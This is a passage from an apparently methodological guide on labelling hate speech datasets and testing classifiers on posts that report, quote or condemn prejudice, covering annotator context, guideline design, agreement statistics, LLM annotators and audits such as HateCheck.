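Labels for counterspeech changed most. Of the comments that annotators called counterspeech after reading the parent, those who hadn't seen the parent called 55.1% neutral, 18.7% hate and only 26.2% counterspeech. (The paper's text describes these figures in the opposite direction, but the rows of its table show the labels given with the parent.) "You're a sick person" was one of the comments that looked like hate without the parent. If annotators never see the parent, nearly a fifth of the counterspeech in a dataset like this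 one could be labelled as hate.

Context can also make a post seem more toxic. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) had a language model write benign and harmful versions of the comments before and after each post. With these added, labels shifted towards toxic for posts about Muslims, women and Black people, and away from toxic for the other five groups. The overall share of posts labelled toxic was 40% both with and without context, so that figure alone would not reveal these changes. Because the conversations are invented, the experiment can't show how often real conversations would change a label.

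*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compares labels for replies to news comments. When raters saw each reply alone, a reply to a toxic comment was 2.48 times as likely to be labelled toxic as a reply to a harmless one. When raters also saw the parent comment, the ratio rose to 3.36. They may have noticed replies that agreed with abuse, or they may have labelled replies toxic just because the parent comment was, which would lead them to mislabel counterspeech. A team can check for the second problem by including some known counterspeech among the posts it gives annotators.

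Language models showed the opposite effect. All seven that Yue and Vance tested gave a lower ratio with the parent than without it, so they can't simply replace human annotators in this kind of experiment. They also tended to label direct address as toxic. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of non-toxic comments without the word "you" but 51% of those with four or more, compared with 6% and 10% for a single human rater. Showing Haiku the parent didn't fix this. Replies that confront someone about prejudice often contain "you", so they are particularly likely to be wrongly flagged.

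Classifiers benefit less consistently from context than annotators do. In Yu and colleagues' test, adding the parent post raised F1 for counterspeech from 0.38 to 0.44. *Context Matters* (Alharthi, Alharthi and colleagues, 2025) also reports substantial improvements in detecting abusive replies on Twitter. But according to *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025), Menini and colleagues' classifier got worse when they simply attached the earlier posts to the text.

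Annotators should see the parent post even if the classifier won't, because the label should record what the author was doing. It is also worth paying a second group to label part of the dataset without the parent post, to help identify posts whose label depends on it. These posts are poor training examples for a classifier that sees only the reply, so the team can leave them out of training but keep them for testing.

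## Instructing annotators and settling disagreements

In the dissertation *Won't you be my neighbor?* (2023), Cinoo Lee found that readers on neighbourhood-based social media were more likely to flag a post about racism its author had experienced than a post about some other bad experience. Moderation algorithms showed the same pattern. Both kinds of post describe something unpleasant, so a negative tone alone can't explain the difference.

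Lee, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *People who share encounters with racism are silenced online by humans and machines*, report that human users and five widely used moderation algorithms, including recent language models, disproportionately flagged posts about encounters with racism as toxic. In a follow-up experiment, Black Americans who merely witnessed this suppression viewed the community and their place in it more negatively.

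The researchers also tested reworded guidelines, which made people across the political spectrum less likely to silence these posts. People who flag a neighbour's post aren't trained annotators, so the effect could differ in size on a labelling project. But a team can change its instructions much more easily than its annotators' opinions, so the wording deserves some effort.

### A short guideline

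A question like "Is this post hateful?" makes annotators judge the content, its source and the author's attitude at once. The guideline below splits these judgments into separate questions, which annotators answer in order after reading the post and its parent.

1. Does the post, or the one it answers, contain or describe prejudice, abuse or a threat? Count quoted words, and acts as well as words. If the answer is no, stop.
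2. Whose prejudice is it: the author's, someone else's or both?
3. What does the author do with it? Answer yes, no or "can't tell" to each of these:
   - Does the author express or endorse it anywhere in the post?
   - Does the author relate what someone else said or did?
   - Does the author challenge or condemn it?

Some cases need rules:

- Approval anywhere in the post counts as endorsement, even if the rest is a report.
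- A report doesn't need quotation marks or a verb such as "said", and neither of them proves that the author disagrees.
- Openers such as "I'm not racist, but" don't change the answer.
- If the author is being sarcastic, go by what the author means.
- Insulting someone for a prejudiced remark isn't prejudice, unless the insult attacks another group.
- Don't judge whether a story is true.

The team then works out the label from the answers. If the answer to the endorsement question is yes, the team labels the post direct harmful speech, whatever the other answers are. If the answer is "can't tell", the post goes to an adjudicator, who has more time and context and makes the final decision. If the answer is no, the post is reported speech, counterspeech or both, depending on the last two answers. If both of those are also no, it is discussion.

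Here is the guideline applied to six hard posts. The answer to the opening question is yes for all of them.

| Post | Whose prejudice? | Endorses? | Relates? | Challenges? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The landlord saw my surname and suddenly the flat was taken." | The landlord's | No | Yes | No | Reported speech |
| "Dad reckons immigrants are lazy. Bit harsh, but he's not wrong." | Dad's and the author's | Yes | Yes | No | Direct harmful speech |
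| "Sure, immigrants are lazy. That's why my mum has three jobs." | Other people's | No | No | Yes | Counterspeech |
| "Why are immigrants so lazy? Genuine question." | The author's | Yes | No | No | Direct harmful speech |
| "People like you make me sick." (reply to "Immigrants are lazy") | The other poster's | No | No | Yes | Counterspeech |
| "'Immigrants are lazy.' Overheard on the bus." | A passenger's, perhaps also the author's | Can't tell | Yes | Can't tell | Adjudicator decides |

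Annotators don't have to decide whether the landlord had an innocent reason, because the post's author isn't expressing prejudice either way. The "genuine question" takes the prejudiced claim for granted, so it doesn't count as discussion.

Annotators' answers about whose prejudice a post contains never affect the label. The question is there to make them work out whose words they are reading before they judge the author.

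Gunturi, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Challenge Racial Stereotypes Online?*, used a similar order to find racial stereotypes on Reddit. They instructed a language model to identify the target group, then the claim about it, then whether the author asserted or reported the claim, before giving a verdict. Their key rule was that the author must "ENDORSE or ASSERT" the stereotype. They didn't compare this order with any other, so it isn't clear how much the order helps.

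### Choosing worked examples

Gunturi, Mun and colleagues gave the model six worked examples, each with a verdict and a brief reason. Three express a stereotype, such as "Every Black guy I've met plays basketball, it's just a fact lol", which turns an anecdote into a general claim. In the other three, the writer reports, refutes or mocks a stereotype. One writer is tired of hearing their father call all Mexicans criminals.

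All three harmless examples make the author's disapproval fairly obvious. An annotator who learned from them alone might conclude that a report is harmless only if its author objects, and so label the manager post harmful because it contains no objection. A better set would pair a report that has no comment from its author with the same report told approvingly. "Dad reckons immigrants are lazy" and "Dad reckons immigrants are lazy, and he's not wrong" show annotators which words change the label.

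The instructions also require a certainty score from 1 to 10, but they define scores of 1 to 4 as "Not a stereotype", while the worked examples of harmless posts have scores of 8 and 9. Despite this contradiction, the model's scores tracked its accuracy well. Human annotators would probably use such a scale inconsistently, so a team should ask them for their verdict and their certainty separately.

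A team also has to decide whether a post's label should depend on the writer's own group. Under Gunturi, Mun and colleagues' rules it doesn't, so "Speaking as an immigrant, we're a lazy lot" would count as a stereotype. That rule suits a study of stereotypes, but in moderation it would remove some self-mocking jokes. It also can't work for reclaimed slurs, which are harmless only because of who uses them.

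### Clues in the wording

Gunturi also led an earlier study, *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (Gunturi, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). The team collected 2,000 acts (posts that commit a racial microaggression) and 1,264 recollections (personal stories about experiencing one) from Reddit and Tumblr. A racial microaggression is a subtle and often unintended expression of racism, such as "You're too pretty for a Black girl".

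The researchers read random samples of both and measured which words most influenced a trained classifier. They found these differences:

| Typical of acts | Typical of recollections |
|---|---|
| Questions that assume a stereotype, such as "Why are black people so bad at swimming?" | Past-tense verbs that set the scene |
| Sweeping words such as "all", "never" and "usually" | People and places, such as "friend", "manager" and "office" |
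| Crime statistics | "White people", to say who caused the discomfort |
| "I", to deny being racist | "I", to describe the author |
| "Them", for Black people | "They", for the people who made the remarks |

Authors of recollections also often mention being the "only Black" person in the room.

These clues can help annotators recognise whether a post expresses, reports or condemns prejudice, but they shouldn't determine the label, because a post that reports prejudice with approval can contain the same clues.

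RoBERTa, the model that also did best on the East Asian data, sorted acts from recollections with 95.4% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for the best of the simpler models. But the researchers had searched for recollections with phrases such as "As a black woman" and for acts with phrases such as "black people". They used 39 Reddit communities, but only four of them for both kinds of post. The classifier could therefore have done well by learning the search phrases and each community's style. It also never had to classify posts that were neither acts nor recollections.

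Gunturi, Mun and colleagues define counter-stories as comments that use a story to challenge the specific stereotype in the post they answer. In one example, a commenter writes, "They called us 'lazy immigrants,' but my mother cleaned offices," and explains that she did this so that the children could stay in school. The definition excludes arguments without a story, general remarks about racism, and comments that seem to disagree with the stereotype but end up reinforcing it.

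Of 6,538 comments that contained stories, 1,312 (20%) were counter-stories. The commenter was the main character in 60% of the counter-stories, and 98% addressed the person who had posted the stereotype. Annotators needed to see that person's post to label the reply accurately.

Toxicity scores are a poor way to tell posts that express stereotypes from counter-stories. At a threshold of 0.5, Google's Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity, flagged only 10.1% of the posts that expressed stereotypes and 9.4% of the counter-stories.

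### The pilot round

A pilot shows where annotators read the guidelines differently. In Gunturi, Mun and colleagues' project, three people labelled 50 posts for stereotypes and 100 comments for counter-stories in several rounds. The team studied their disagreements and then revised the guidelines.

Gunturi, Kumar and colleagues began with 90-minute workshops in which 15 participants discussed 20 examples and explained which words had led to their judgements. The participants then labelled about 300 posts each at home, and their agreement on acts had a kappa of 0.77. The paper reports at least three labels for every post, but 15 people labelling 300 posts each could give three labels to only about 1,500 of the 3,264 posts. The kappa may therefore describe less than half of the dataset.

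A pilot should contain a much larger share of reports, counterspeech and bare quotations than a random sample would, or annotators will see hardly any. The team should use new posts after each revision of the guideline, because annotators who have just discussed a post will tend to agree about it even if the new rule is no clearer than the old one.

The team should also calculate agreement for each class. Suppose annotators A and B label 200 posts as follows.

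| | B: direct | B: report | B: other |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: direct** | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| **A: report** | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| **A: other** | 0 | 5 | 100 |

They agree on 170 posts (85%) and would agree on 41% by chance, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41), or about 0.74. Most teams would be happy with that. To get the kappa for reports, the team merges the other two classes. Observed agreement is still 85%, but chance agreement rises to 78% because both annotators label most posts as something other than a report, so kappa falls to about 0.31.

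In 20 of the 30 disagreements in the table, one annotator labelled the post direct harmful speech and the other labelled it a report, so the label could determine whether a victim's post comes down. The other ten disagreements don't affect moderation. A team with limited time should work on the rule that separates reports from direct harmful speech.

### How annotators' identity and attitudes matter

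Some disagreements will remain however often the instructions are revised, because annotators know different things. Six of the 15 participants in Gunturi, Kumar and colleagues' workshops were Black. Some of the non-Black participants thought "Do Black people even tan?" was an innocent question. Three non-Black participants read a claim that Black people had caused 90% of violent outbreaks as a plain statistic, while all the Black participants pointed out its potential harm.

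These participants disagreed about the guideline's opening question, whether a post contains prejudice. The paper's examples don't show Black and non-Black participants disagreeing about whether someone who tells a story endorses the prejudice in it. Members of the targeted group may therefore be most valuable for recognising prejudice, and less essential for judging whether an author endorses, reports or condemns it.

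Attitudes can matter as well. Jiang and colleagues had 43 crowd workers relabel 1,200 posts from EDOS and 400 from a dataset on misogyny, using the relevant parts of the original instructions. The workers also filled in questionnaires about their social attitudes. Compared with workers who had moderate scores:

- Those with high scores for authoritarianism had about 14 times the odds of labelling a post sexist.
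- Those with high scores for social dominance, who accept hierarchies between groups, had about 80% lower odds.
- Those with high scores for hostile neosexism, which includes the belief that feminism unfairly disadvantages men, also had about 80% lower odds.

These figures are very rough. The 95% confidence interval for authoritarianism runs from about 2 to about 90 times the odds, and workers with very high scores did not differ significantly from those with moderate scores. Gender had no significant effect after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

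The workers agreed barely more than chance would predict, with a score of 0.02 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. Their majority labels matched the original ones for 70.8% of posts, and the number of posts labelled sexist or misogynistic rose from 346 to 503. These figures imply that about 312 posts gained the label and about 155, nearly half of the original positives, lost it. Because these changes occurred when different people applied the same instructions, a written guideline without training may achieve very little.

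*Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026) studied identity on a much larger scale, using 16,221 Americans' judgements of 102,463 comments. After adjustment for other characteristics, the predicted chance of wanting a comment removed was 33% for women and 30% for men. It was 39% for Asian respondents, 35% for Black respondents and 33% for Hispanic respondents, all higher than for white respondents. Women wanted more comments removed than men did, although they didn't rate the same comments as more toxic. A question about removal therefore also measures opinions about moderation, which is a good reason to ask annotators instead what the commenter is doing.

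Chen and Lee also simulated teams of 20 moderators. Moderation removed 22.5% of the toxicity that women perceived when 10% of the team were men, and 12% when 90% were men. Black users benefited least in all four simulations that used realistic team demographics. But this measure counts the removal of anything a group finds toxic as a benefit, which could include a victim's account of racism. It therefore can't show whether a more diverse team would make fewer mistakes about posts that report prejudice.

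### One reading or many

In 2022, Paul Röttger and colleagues described two ways to handle disagreements between annotators. Under prescriptive guidelines, all annotators apply the same reading, so a disagreement means that somebody made a mistake or that a rule is unclear. Under descriptive guidelines, annotators give their own views, and their disagreements are part of the result.

Fortuna, Domínguez and colleagues (2022), in *Directions for NLP Practices Applied to Online Hate Speech Detection*, object to reducing annotators' views to a single majority label. If three annotators agree that cats are better than dogs, their agreement shows only that they share a preference. A majority vote also erases minority views when each post has only a few annotators. They recommend narrower definitions that specify which groups a model should protect, and scales that measure different aspects of hate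 speech.

Their objection is strongest for questions such as how offensive a post is, and weaker for whether its author endorses a prejudice. Annotators can misjudge whether the person who wrote "Bit harsh, but he's not wrong" agrees with Dad, but the answer is not a matter of taste. A team building a moderation dataset should therefore have annotators apply one definition of endorsement, and record their differing views on how severe or hurtful a post is.

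Recording many views is expensive. Jiang and colleagues cite a finding that around 12 annotators per post, four times the usual three, are enough to capture disagreement about sexist language. Whichever approach a team chooses, it should publish every annotator's answers, because nobody can recover them from a majority label.

### Adjudication

Adjudicators should review every post on which annotators disagree about endorsement or answer "can't tell". They should also review a random sample of the posts on which annotators agree, because annotators can make the same mistake.

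Gunturi, Kumar and colleagues used the Black participants' labels to settle disagreements among the other annotators. This gave the final say to people who know the stereotypes from experience. But it relied on six people aged 19 to 25 who had answered a campus advertisement, and other Black Americans might have labelled the posts differently.

Adjudicators should see all the context the team saved and write down a reason for each decision. If the same reason keeps coming up, the team should turn it into a rule and recheck the earlier posts it affects. Posts that remain unclear are best left out of the training data, because either label would be arbitrary.

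### Language models as annotators

Language models can now apply an endorsement rule about as consistently as people. Gunturi, Mun and colleagues compared several models with their human annotators, then used the model that agreed best with the annotators, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, to label 25,549 posts and 6,538 comments.

| | Stereotypes | Counter-stories |
|---|---|---|
| Three people with one another | 86%, kappa 0.73 | 82%, kappa 0.64 |
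| Sonnet 4.6 with their majority vote | 88%, kappa 0.76 | 86%, kappa 0.72 |

The model's higher figures don't show that it is the better annotator. A majority vote cancels out some individual annotators' mistakes, so it is easier to agree with than a single annotator. The samples are also small, and with 100 comments the margin of error on 86% is about seven percentage points either way.

The researchers then read about 100 comments that Sonnet hadn't labelled as counter-stories, and found that about 2% should have been. In one, the commenter answered the stereotype that Asian students cheat by describing widespread cheating at their own school. Sonnet labelled the comment as a story, but not as one that challenged the stereotype. If the same rate held across all 5,226 comments that Sonnet rejected, it would have missed about 105 counter-stories, compared with the 1,312 it found.

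Adding worked examples to the counter-story instructions did not significantly change the model's agreement with people. A team therefore can't assume that what helps its human annotators will also help a model.

The question the model is asked may matter more. The language models that Lee, Gligorić and colleagues tested as toxicity detectors disproportionately flagged accounts of racism, and those that Yue and Vance tested tended to treat the word "you" as toxic. Sonnet had an explicit rule that reporting a stereotype doesn't count as endorsing it. The studies used different models and posts, so they don't prove that the rule made the difference, but including one takes almost no effort.

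A team could have a model answer the guideline's questions for every post, and have people check each post where the model finds both a report and an endorsement, because a mistake there could label a victim's account as direct harmful speech. People should also label a few hundred reports and pieces of counterspeech without seeing the model's answers. Otherwise, the team couldn't tell whether a classifier trained on the model's labels had learned the model's mistakes.

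## Testing a classifier on posts that quote or condemn hate

Teams usually test a classifier on posts they set aside from the dataset before training. This test set has the same gaps and wrong labels as the training data, so a classifier can flag most counterspeech as hateful and still get a good overall score. To find this error, a team needs a separate set of posts that report, condemn or discuss hate. It needs to check the labels on those posts and count the mistakes for each kind.

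### The counterspeech tests in HateCheck

In *HATECHECK*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) describe a test suite for hate speech classifiers that several later studies have reused. They first interviewed 21 people who work on online hate at 16 British, German and American organisations. Several were worried about how systems handle counterspeech. One said that people "will be quoting someone, calling that person out", and that the system picks up these posts.

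HateCheck has 29 tests, each for one kind of sentence. Eighteen use hateful sentences, and the other eleven use harmless sentences that resemble them. The team wrote most of the sentences as templates, such as "I hate [group]", and filled in seven groups, including women, Muslims and immigrants. Five annotators then labelled every sentence, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.93. If fewer than four of them agreed with the intended label, the team dropped the sentence and all others made from the same template, which left 3,728 sentences.

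Two of the tests cover counterspeech. Test F20 has 173 cases that quote hate in order to denounce it, such as "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful." Test F21 has 141 cases that denounce hate without quoting it, such as "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting."

In late 2020 and early 2021, the team ran HateCheck on two commercial services, Google's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja, and on two BERT models trained on different collections of tweets. The table gives the percentage of cases that each system labelled correctly.

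| System | Hateful (2,563) | All harmless (1,165) | F20, quotes hate (173) | F21, refers to hate (141) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on 24,783 tweets | 75.5 | 36.0 | 26.6 | 29.1 |
| BERT, trained on 99,996 tweets | 65.5 | 48.5 | 32.9 | 29.8 |
| Perspective | 89.5 | 48.2 | 15.6 | 18.4 |
| SiftNinja | 9.0 | 86.6 | 79.8 | 79.4 |

Perspective classified the most cases correctly overall (76.6%), but it flagged more than four in five pieces of counterspeech. It flagged 98.6% of the sentences that call a group scum or something similar, and 84.4% of the sentences that quote hate to condemn it. The condemnation around the quotation seems to have had little effect on whether Perspective flagged a sentence.

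SiftNinja correctly left about 80% of the counterspeech unflagged, but only because it flagged so little of anything. It flagged 9% of the hateful cases, less than half its rate for counterspeech. A team that compared the four systems only on the two counterspeech columns would have chosen SiftNinja, the least useful of them.

The BERT models had macro F1 scores of about 70% on held-out tweets from their own datasets, close to the best results then achieved on such data. Nobody could have predicted from these scores that the models would flag around 70% of counterspeech.

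HateCheck's sentences average nine words and have no parent post. Every case in F20 and F21 openly denounces the hate, and none of the 29 tests covers a plain report like the manager post. A classifier could pass both counterspeech tests by learning that words such as "hurtful" make a sentence harmless, and still flag a post that only reports what a manager said. Röttger and colleagues point out that a good result on a test shows only that the classifier lacks one particular weakness.

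### Newer models on the same tests

Das, Pandey and Mukherjee (2023), in *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection*, ran the English HateCheck tests on gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. It scored 99.7% on hateful cases and 78.6% on harmless ones, averaging 89.2%. (The paper calls these F1 scores, but they match the accuracy figures it gives for the individual tests.) The model did worse on counterspeech, correctly classifying 41.0% of the cases that quote hate to condemn it (F20) and 59.6% of those that condemn it by referring to it directly (F21). By these figures, counterspeech accounted for about 159 of the model's 249 false alarms (64%), although it makes up only 27% of HateCheck's harmless cases.

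The model did much worse in some other languages, getting 1.4% of the quoting cases right in Arabic and 8.2% in Hindi. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) has since extended both counterspeech tests to Southeast Asian languages, including Vietnamese and Malay.

Small open models, which a team can run on its own computers, also did badly. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) tested three of them with many definitions of hate speech in the prompt. On average, Llama-3-8B wrongly flagged 94% of the counterspeech that quoted hate, Flan-T5-XL 85% and Mistral-7B 77%. They did better on counterspeech that referred to hate without quoting it, but still wrongly flagged 80%, 69% and 42% of it respectively.

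The largest current models do far better. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) tested several systems on all 3,728 cases. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol reached a macro F1 of 0.976 and its GPT-5.6 Luna 0.974. CoPE, a smaller model trained to apply whatever policy it is given, reached 0.936. The instructions were to interpret counterspeech by its meaning rather than by the presence of hateful wording.

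These scores cover all 29 tests, but they limit how many mistakes a model can have made on counterspeech. If Sol caught every hateful case, its score of 0.976 allows at most 77 false alarms. Even if all 77 were on counterspeech, Sol would have got 237 of the 314 counterspeech cases right, or 75%. The real figure is probably higher. CoPE's macro F1 of 0.936 would please most teams, but by the same calculation it allows 196 false alarms, so CoPE may have got as little as 38% of the counterspeech right.

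Paschalides and colleagues acknowledge that newer models may have seen HateCheck's cases in training, because it has been public for years. Real posts are also harder to classify. In HateXplain, a dataset of posts from Twitter and Gab, Luna found 94% of the hateful posts, but only 49% of the posts it flagged were labelled hateful. Some of those labels may be wrong, and the researchers had to borrow a definition because HateXplain's annotation instructions are unpublished. Still, Luna's near-perfect score on HateCheck was a poor guide to how many false alarms it would raise on other data.

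### Replies written by experts

In 2024, Gligorić and colleagues tested classifiers on longer counterspeech that experts had written in reply to hateful statements. In one task, a language model classified each text as using harmful language or mentioning it. In the other, a language model or an ordinary classifier labelled each text as hate speech or not. The researchers also ran both tasks on misinformation.

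The table shows some of the results for hate speech detection, in percentages with the paper's margins of error.

| System | Counterspeech wrongly flagged | Hate speech missed |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen HateBERT | 24.4 ± 10.0 | 77.8 ± 7.2 |
| Perspective, identity attack score | 21.1 ± 7.5 | 33.3 ± 9.7 |
| Perspective, toxicity score | 20.0 ± 7.5 | 36.7 ± 9.2 |
| Perspective, insult score | 4.4 ± 3.9 | 61.1 ± 9.9 |
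| GPT-3.5-turbo | 11.1 ± 6.1 | 22.2 ± 8.1 |
| GPT-4 | 8.9 ± 5.0 | 20.0 ± 7.5 |

All of these systems are now old, and the margins of error are wide. Every rate is a multiple of one in 90, which suggests that the test used 90 replies. If so, GPT-4 flagged eight of them and GPT-3.5-turbo ten, a difference too small to show which was better. Perspective's insult score seems the least likely to flag counterspeech wrongly, but it missed most of the hate, much as SiftNinja did.

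Perspective's identity attack score flagged 21% of these replies but 84% of the cases in HateCheck's F20. Google may have changed the model between the two tests. The posts are also very different. HateCheck's sentences consist largely of a blunt insult, while an expert's reply may include fifty words on medieval history. A classifier's false positive rate depends on the posts it is tested on, so a team can't assume the rate will be the same on its own platform.

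On the first task, GPT-4 mistook 20% of the replies to hate speech for uses of harmful language. On the second task, across hate speech and misinformation combined, it wrongly flagged 15.78% of the replies it had mistaken for uses, compared with 4.54% of those it had recognised as mentions. Confusing mention with use may cause wrong flags, but some replies may simply be hard to interpret, which would produce mistakes on both tasks without one causing the other. Explaining the distinction in the prompt also reduced the wrong flags, which is stronger evidence that the confusion causes them.

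The rates varied with the group under attack. GPT-4 flagged 12.15% of the replies to hate against Jews, 9.09% for people of colour and 4.83% for Muslims, but only 1.18% for women and 0.76% for migrants. The replies about Jews and migrants differ in much more than the group's name, so the name may not explain the gap. HateCheck's templates are better for this comparison because only the name changes. One of the BERT models correctly labelled 35% of the template sentences about women and between 69% and 74% of the same sentences about each of the other groups, though these figures combine hateful and harmless cases.

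GPT-4 seemed to make more errors on posts with quotation marks. It flagged 28.57% of the replies to hate speech that contained them and 7.23% of those that didn't. In a set of 90 replies, these percentages correspond to two out of seven and six out of 83, so the higher rate rests on two replies. The larger misinformation test showed the same pattern, with rates of 25% and 9.84%. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people put quotation marks around the most severe language, in which case the language may cause the errors rather than the marks. A team could check this by testing the same posts with and without the marks.

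The models also made fewer mistakes on misinformation when the reply called a claim "fake" or "lies" than when its disagreement was subtle. They may therefore be more likely to mislabel posts in which people report what happened to them and leave readers to draw the conclusion.

### Five commercial services

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited Perspective and moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Between March and August 2024, they sent the services more than five million queries, using posts from four datasets. They conclude that the services remove too much counterspeech.

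The direct evidence for this comes from a sample of 928 false positives that two of the researchers read and sorted by type. The table gives the main types as a percentage of each service's false positives.

| Type of harmless post | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterspeech | 9 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| Descriptive statement | 16 | 35 | 9 | 12 | 16 |
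| Neutral statement naming a group | 20 | 18 | 27 | 15 | 6 |
| Post containing a slur | 16 | 5 | 16 | 13 | 23 |
| Reclaimed language | 6 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 0 |

These are shares of the errors, not false positive rates. If nine of a service's 100 false positives are counterspeech, it may have flagged nine out of ten pieces of counterspeech in the data or nine out of 900. The audit therefore shows that all five services sometimes flagged counterspeech, but not how often. Calculating the rate would also require a count of the counterspeech that the services let through.

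Counterspeech was a small part of what these services got wrong, and the same is probably true on a real platform. According to *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), the main source of false alarms on real tweets was offensive language that attacks no protected group, which made up 38% of the tweets that classifiers had scored as most hateful. A team that wants to reduce its total number of false positives should start with that kind of language. But a classifier could still mislabel a large share of all counterspeech, even if those mistakes are a small share of its errors, and only a separate test on counterspeech will show whether it does.

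The false positive rate for any one service also depended heavily on the dataset. Perspective's rate was 42.3% on HateXplain and 1.2% on ToxiGen, which consists of machine-written sentences. On ToxiGen, though, Perspective also missed 75.4% of the hate.

### Reclaimed slurs

*Policy Over Purpose*, the November 2026 audit, tested eight language models on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. Four of the models were general-purpose, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and four were built for moderation, such as Meta's LlamaGuard 3. Perspective, which Google is retiring, served as a comparison. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post, and the researchers used the majority view of whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory.

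No system agreed well with the community. Across all three slurs, kappa ranged from -0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word, almost every system scored below zero, meaning agreement was worse than chance, and the best, Llama 3, scored 0.04. About 59% of the posts used a slur in a reclaimed way, so labelling every post "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model were more accurate, and only with extra definitions in the prompt. As a group, models built for moderation did no better than general-purpose ones.

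WildGuard, one of the moderation models, flagged every reclaimed post, but it was made to check requests that people send to chatbots, not social media posts. The result is a good reason not to use WildGuard on social media, but it is weak evidence of how well the model does the job it was made for. Some of the other systems returned only a general warning, which the researchers counted as "derogatory". None of the eight systems is among the strongest models now available, so the newest ones may do better.

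A classifier that relies on the presence of a slur will flag reclaimed and quoted slurs along with attacks, because the word is the same in all three. But someone who reclaims a slur uses it as their own word rather than attributing it to someone else, so a classifier that could separate use from mention perfectly would still get reclaimed slurs wrong.

The evidence that a post is quoting hate or reclaiming a slur is also in different places. The rest of the post, or the post it answers, often shows that an author is quoting somebody. With a reclaimed slur, a lot depends on who the author is, which the text may not show. The annotators in this audit had to assume that the author belonged to the group, and a moderator who doesn't know whether that is true can't be sure that the label applies. Teams should therefore test the two kinds of post separately, and shouldn't use poor results on reclaimed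 slurs to judge how a classifier treats quotations.

### Why classifiers flag these posts

Much of the evidence suggests that classifiers rely on individual words. SiftNinja flagged only half of HateCheck's hateful sentences with slurs, but 81.5% of its non-hateful sentences with reclaimed slurs. Perspective flagged 96.2% of non-hateful sentences such as "No [group] deserves to die."

Hartmann and colleagues used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word in a text raised or lowered its score, to find the words that contributed most to false alarms. These included names of groups, such as "gay", "muslim" and "jews". They also replaced names of minorities with names of majority groups, leaving the rest of each sentence unchanged. On a scale from 0 to 1, sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than the same sentences with the majority term.

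Classifiers can learn that a word has harmless uses. Perspective passed 98% of HateCheck's harmless sentences with swear words and flagged every hateful sentence with swear words, probably because people often swear harmlessly and its training data contained many examples. By contrast, annotators had labelled as hate speech 85% of the HateXplain sentences in which Hartmann and colleagues found neutral names for marginalised groups. A classifier trained on such data is unlikely to learn to treat "gay" as a neutral word.

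Training data can also contain the right posts with the wrong labels, as van Aken and colleagues found when they read comments that merely cited something toxic. HateCheck can't distinguish wrong labels from missing examples. Two BERT models of the same type, trained on different data, got 20.6% and 58.7% of its neutral sentences right, such as "I live with two [group]". This shows that the data matters, but not which fault it has. A team can find out by searching its training data for the posts most similar to each false positive and reading their labels. If similar reports are labelled hateful, the annotation is at fault. If there are no similar reports, the team needs to collect some.

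The third cause is missing context. It is the hardest to detect with a list of sentences, because no classifier can reliably label a reply such as "People like you make me sick" without the post it answers.

A few small changes to a post can suggest why a classifier flagged it. Suppose a classifier flags "My manager told me today that immigrants are lazy."

| Changed version | Result | Likely explanation |
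|---|---|---|
| "My manager told me today that immigrants are punctual." | Still flagged | It reacts to the name of the group |
| "My manager told me today that immigrants are lazy. That's a lie." | Passes | It needs an explicit objection |
| "My manager told me today, 'Immigrants are lazy.'" | Passes | It relies on quotation marks |
| The original, with the parent post "What's the worst thing you've heard at work?" | Passes | It lacked context |

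Testing one post gives little evidence, since any change can push a borderline score past the threshold. The team should make the same changes to a few dozen false positives and see which changes usually alter the result.

### Counterspeech that is itself hostile

Some counterspeech gets a high toxicity score because it is rude. Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers*, studied replies to people who posted hate speech on their first visit to one of 104 Reddit forums devoted to hate. They used a language model to find the counterspeech and Perspective to score toxicity. On average, counterspeech scored lower than hate speech but 88% higher than the other replies in the same forums.

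The researchers suspected that quoted hate might explain this counterspeech's high scores, and cited Gligorić and colleagues. They removed quoted text from the counterspeech, replaced common slurs with neutral terms and scored it again. The average scores were "extremely similar", so quoted hate was evidently not the main reason for the high scores.

The check has three limitations. Removing quoted text probably leaves behind paraphrases and unmarked quotations, which are common in informal posts. Judging by a sample the researchers read, the language model probably mislabelled about one in five of the replies it identified as counterspeech. The researchers also compared average scores, so they didn't measure how many replies would have passed a threshold once the quotations were removed.

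Even so, the finding is believable, and it doesn't contradict the earlier tests. Experts who write model replies seldom insult anyone, so a classifier that flags their replies must be reacting to something else, such as the quoted claim or the name of a group. But people arguing in a hate forum insult each other freely. Perspective defines toxic comments as rude or disrespectful ones likely to make someone leave a discussion, so a high score for an insulting reply is correct.

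If a classifier flags counterspeech that contains an insult, whether that is a false positive depends on what the classifier is supposed to detect. "You're a moron, immigrants work harder than you do" isn't hate speech, so a hate speech classifier should pass it. A platform that also bans personal insults might have good reason to remove it. A test set should therefore mark which counterspeech contains insults, so that the team can report the two groups separately. Otherwise, a high error rate could mean either that the classifier can't recognise quotation or that the test set contained many insults.

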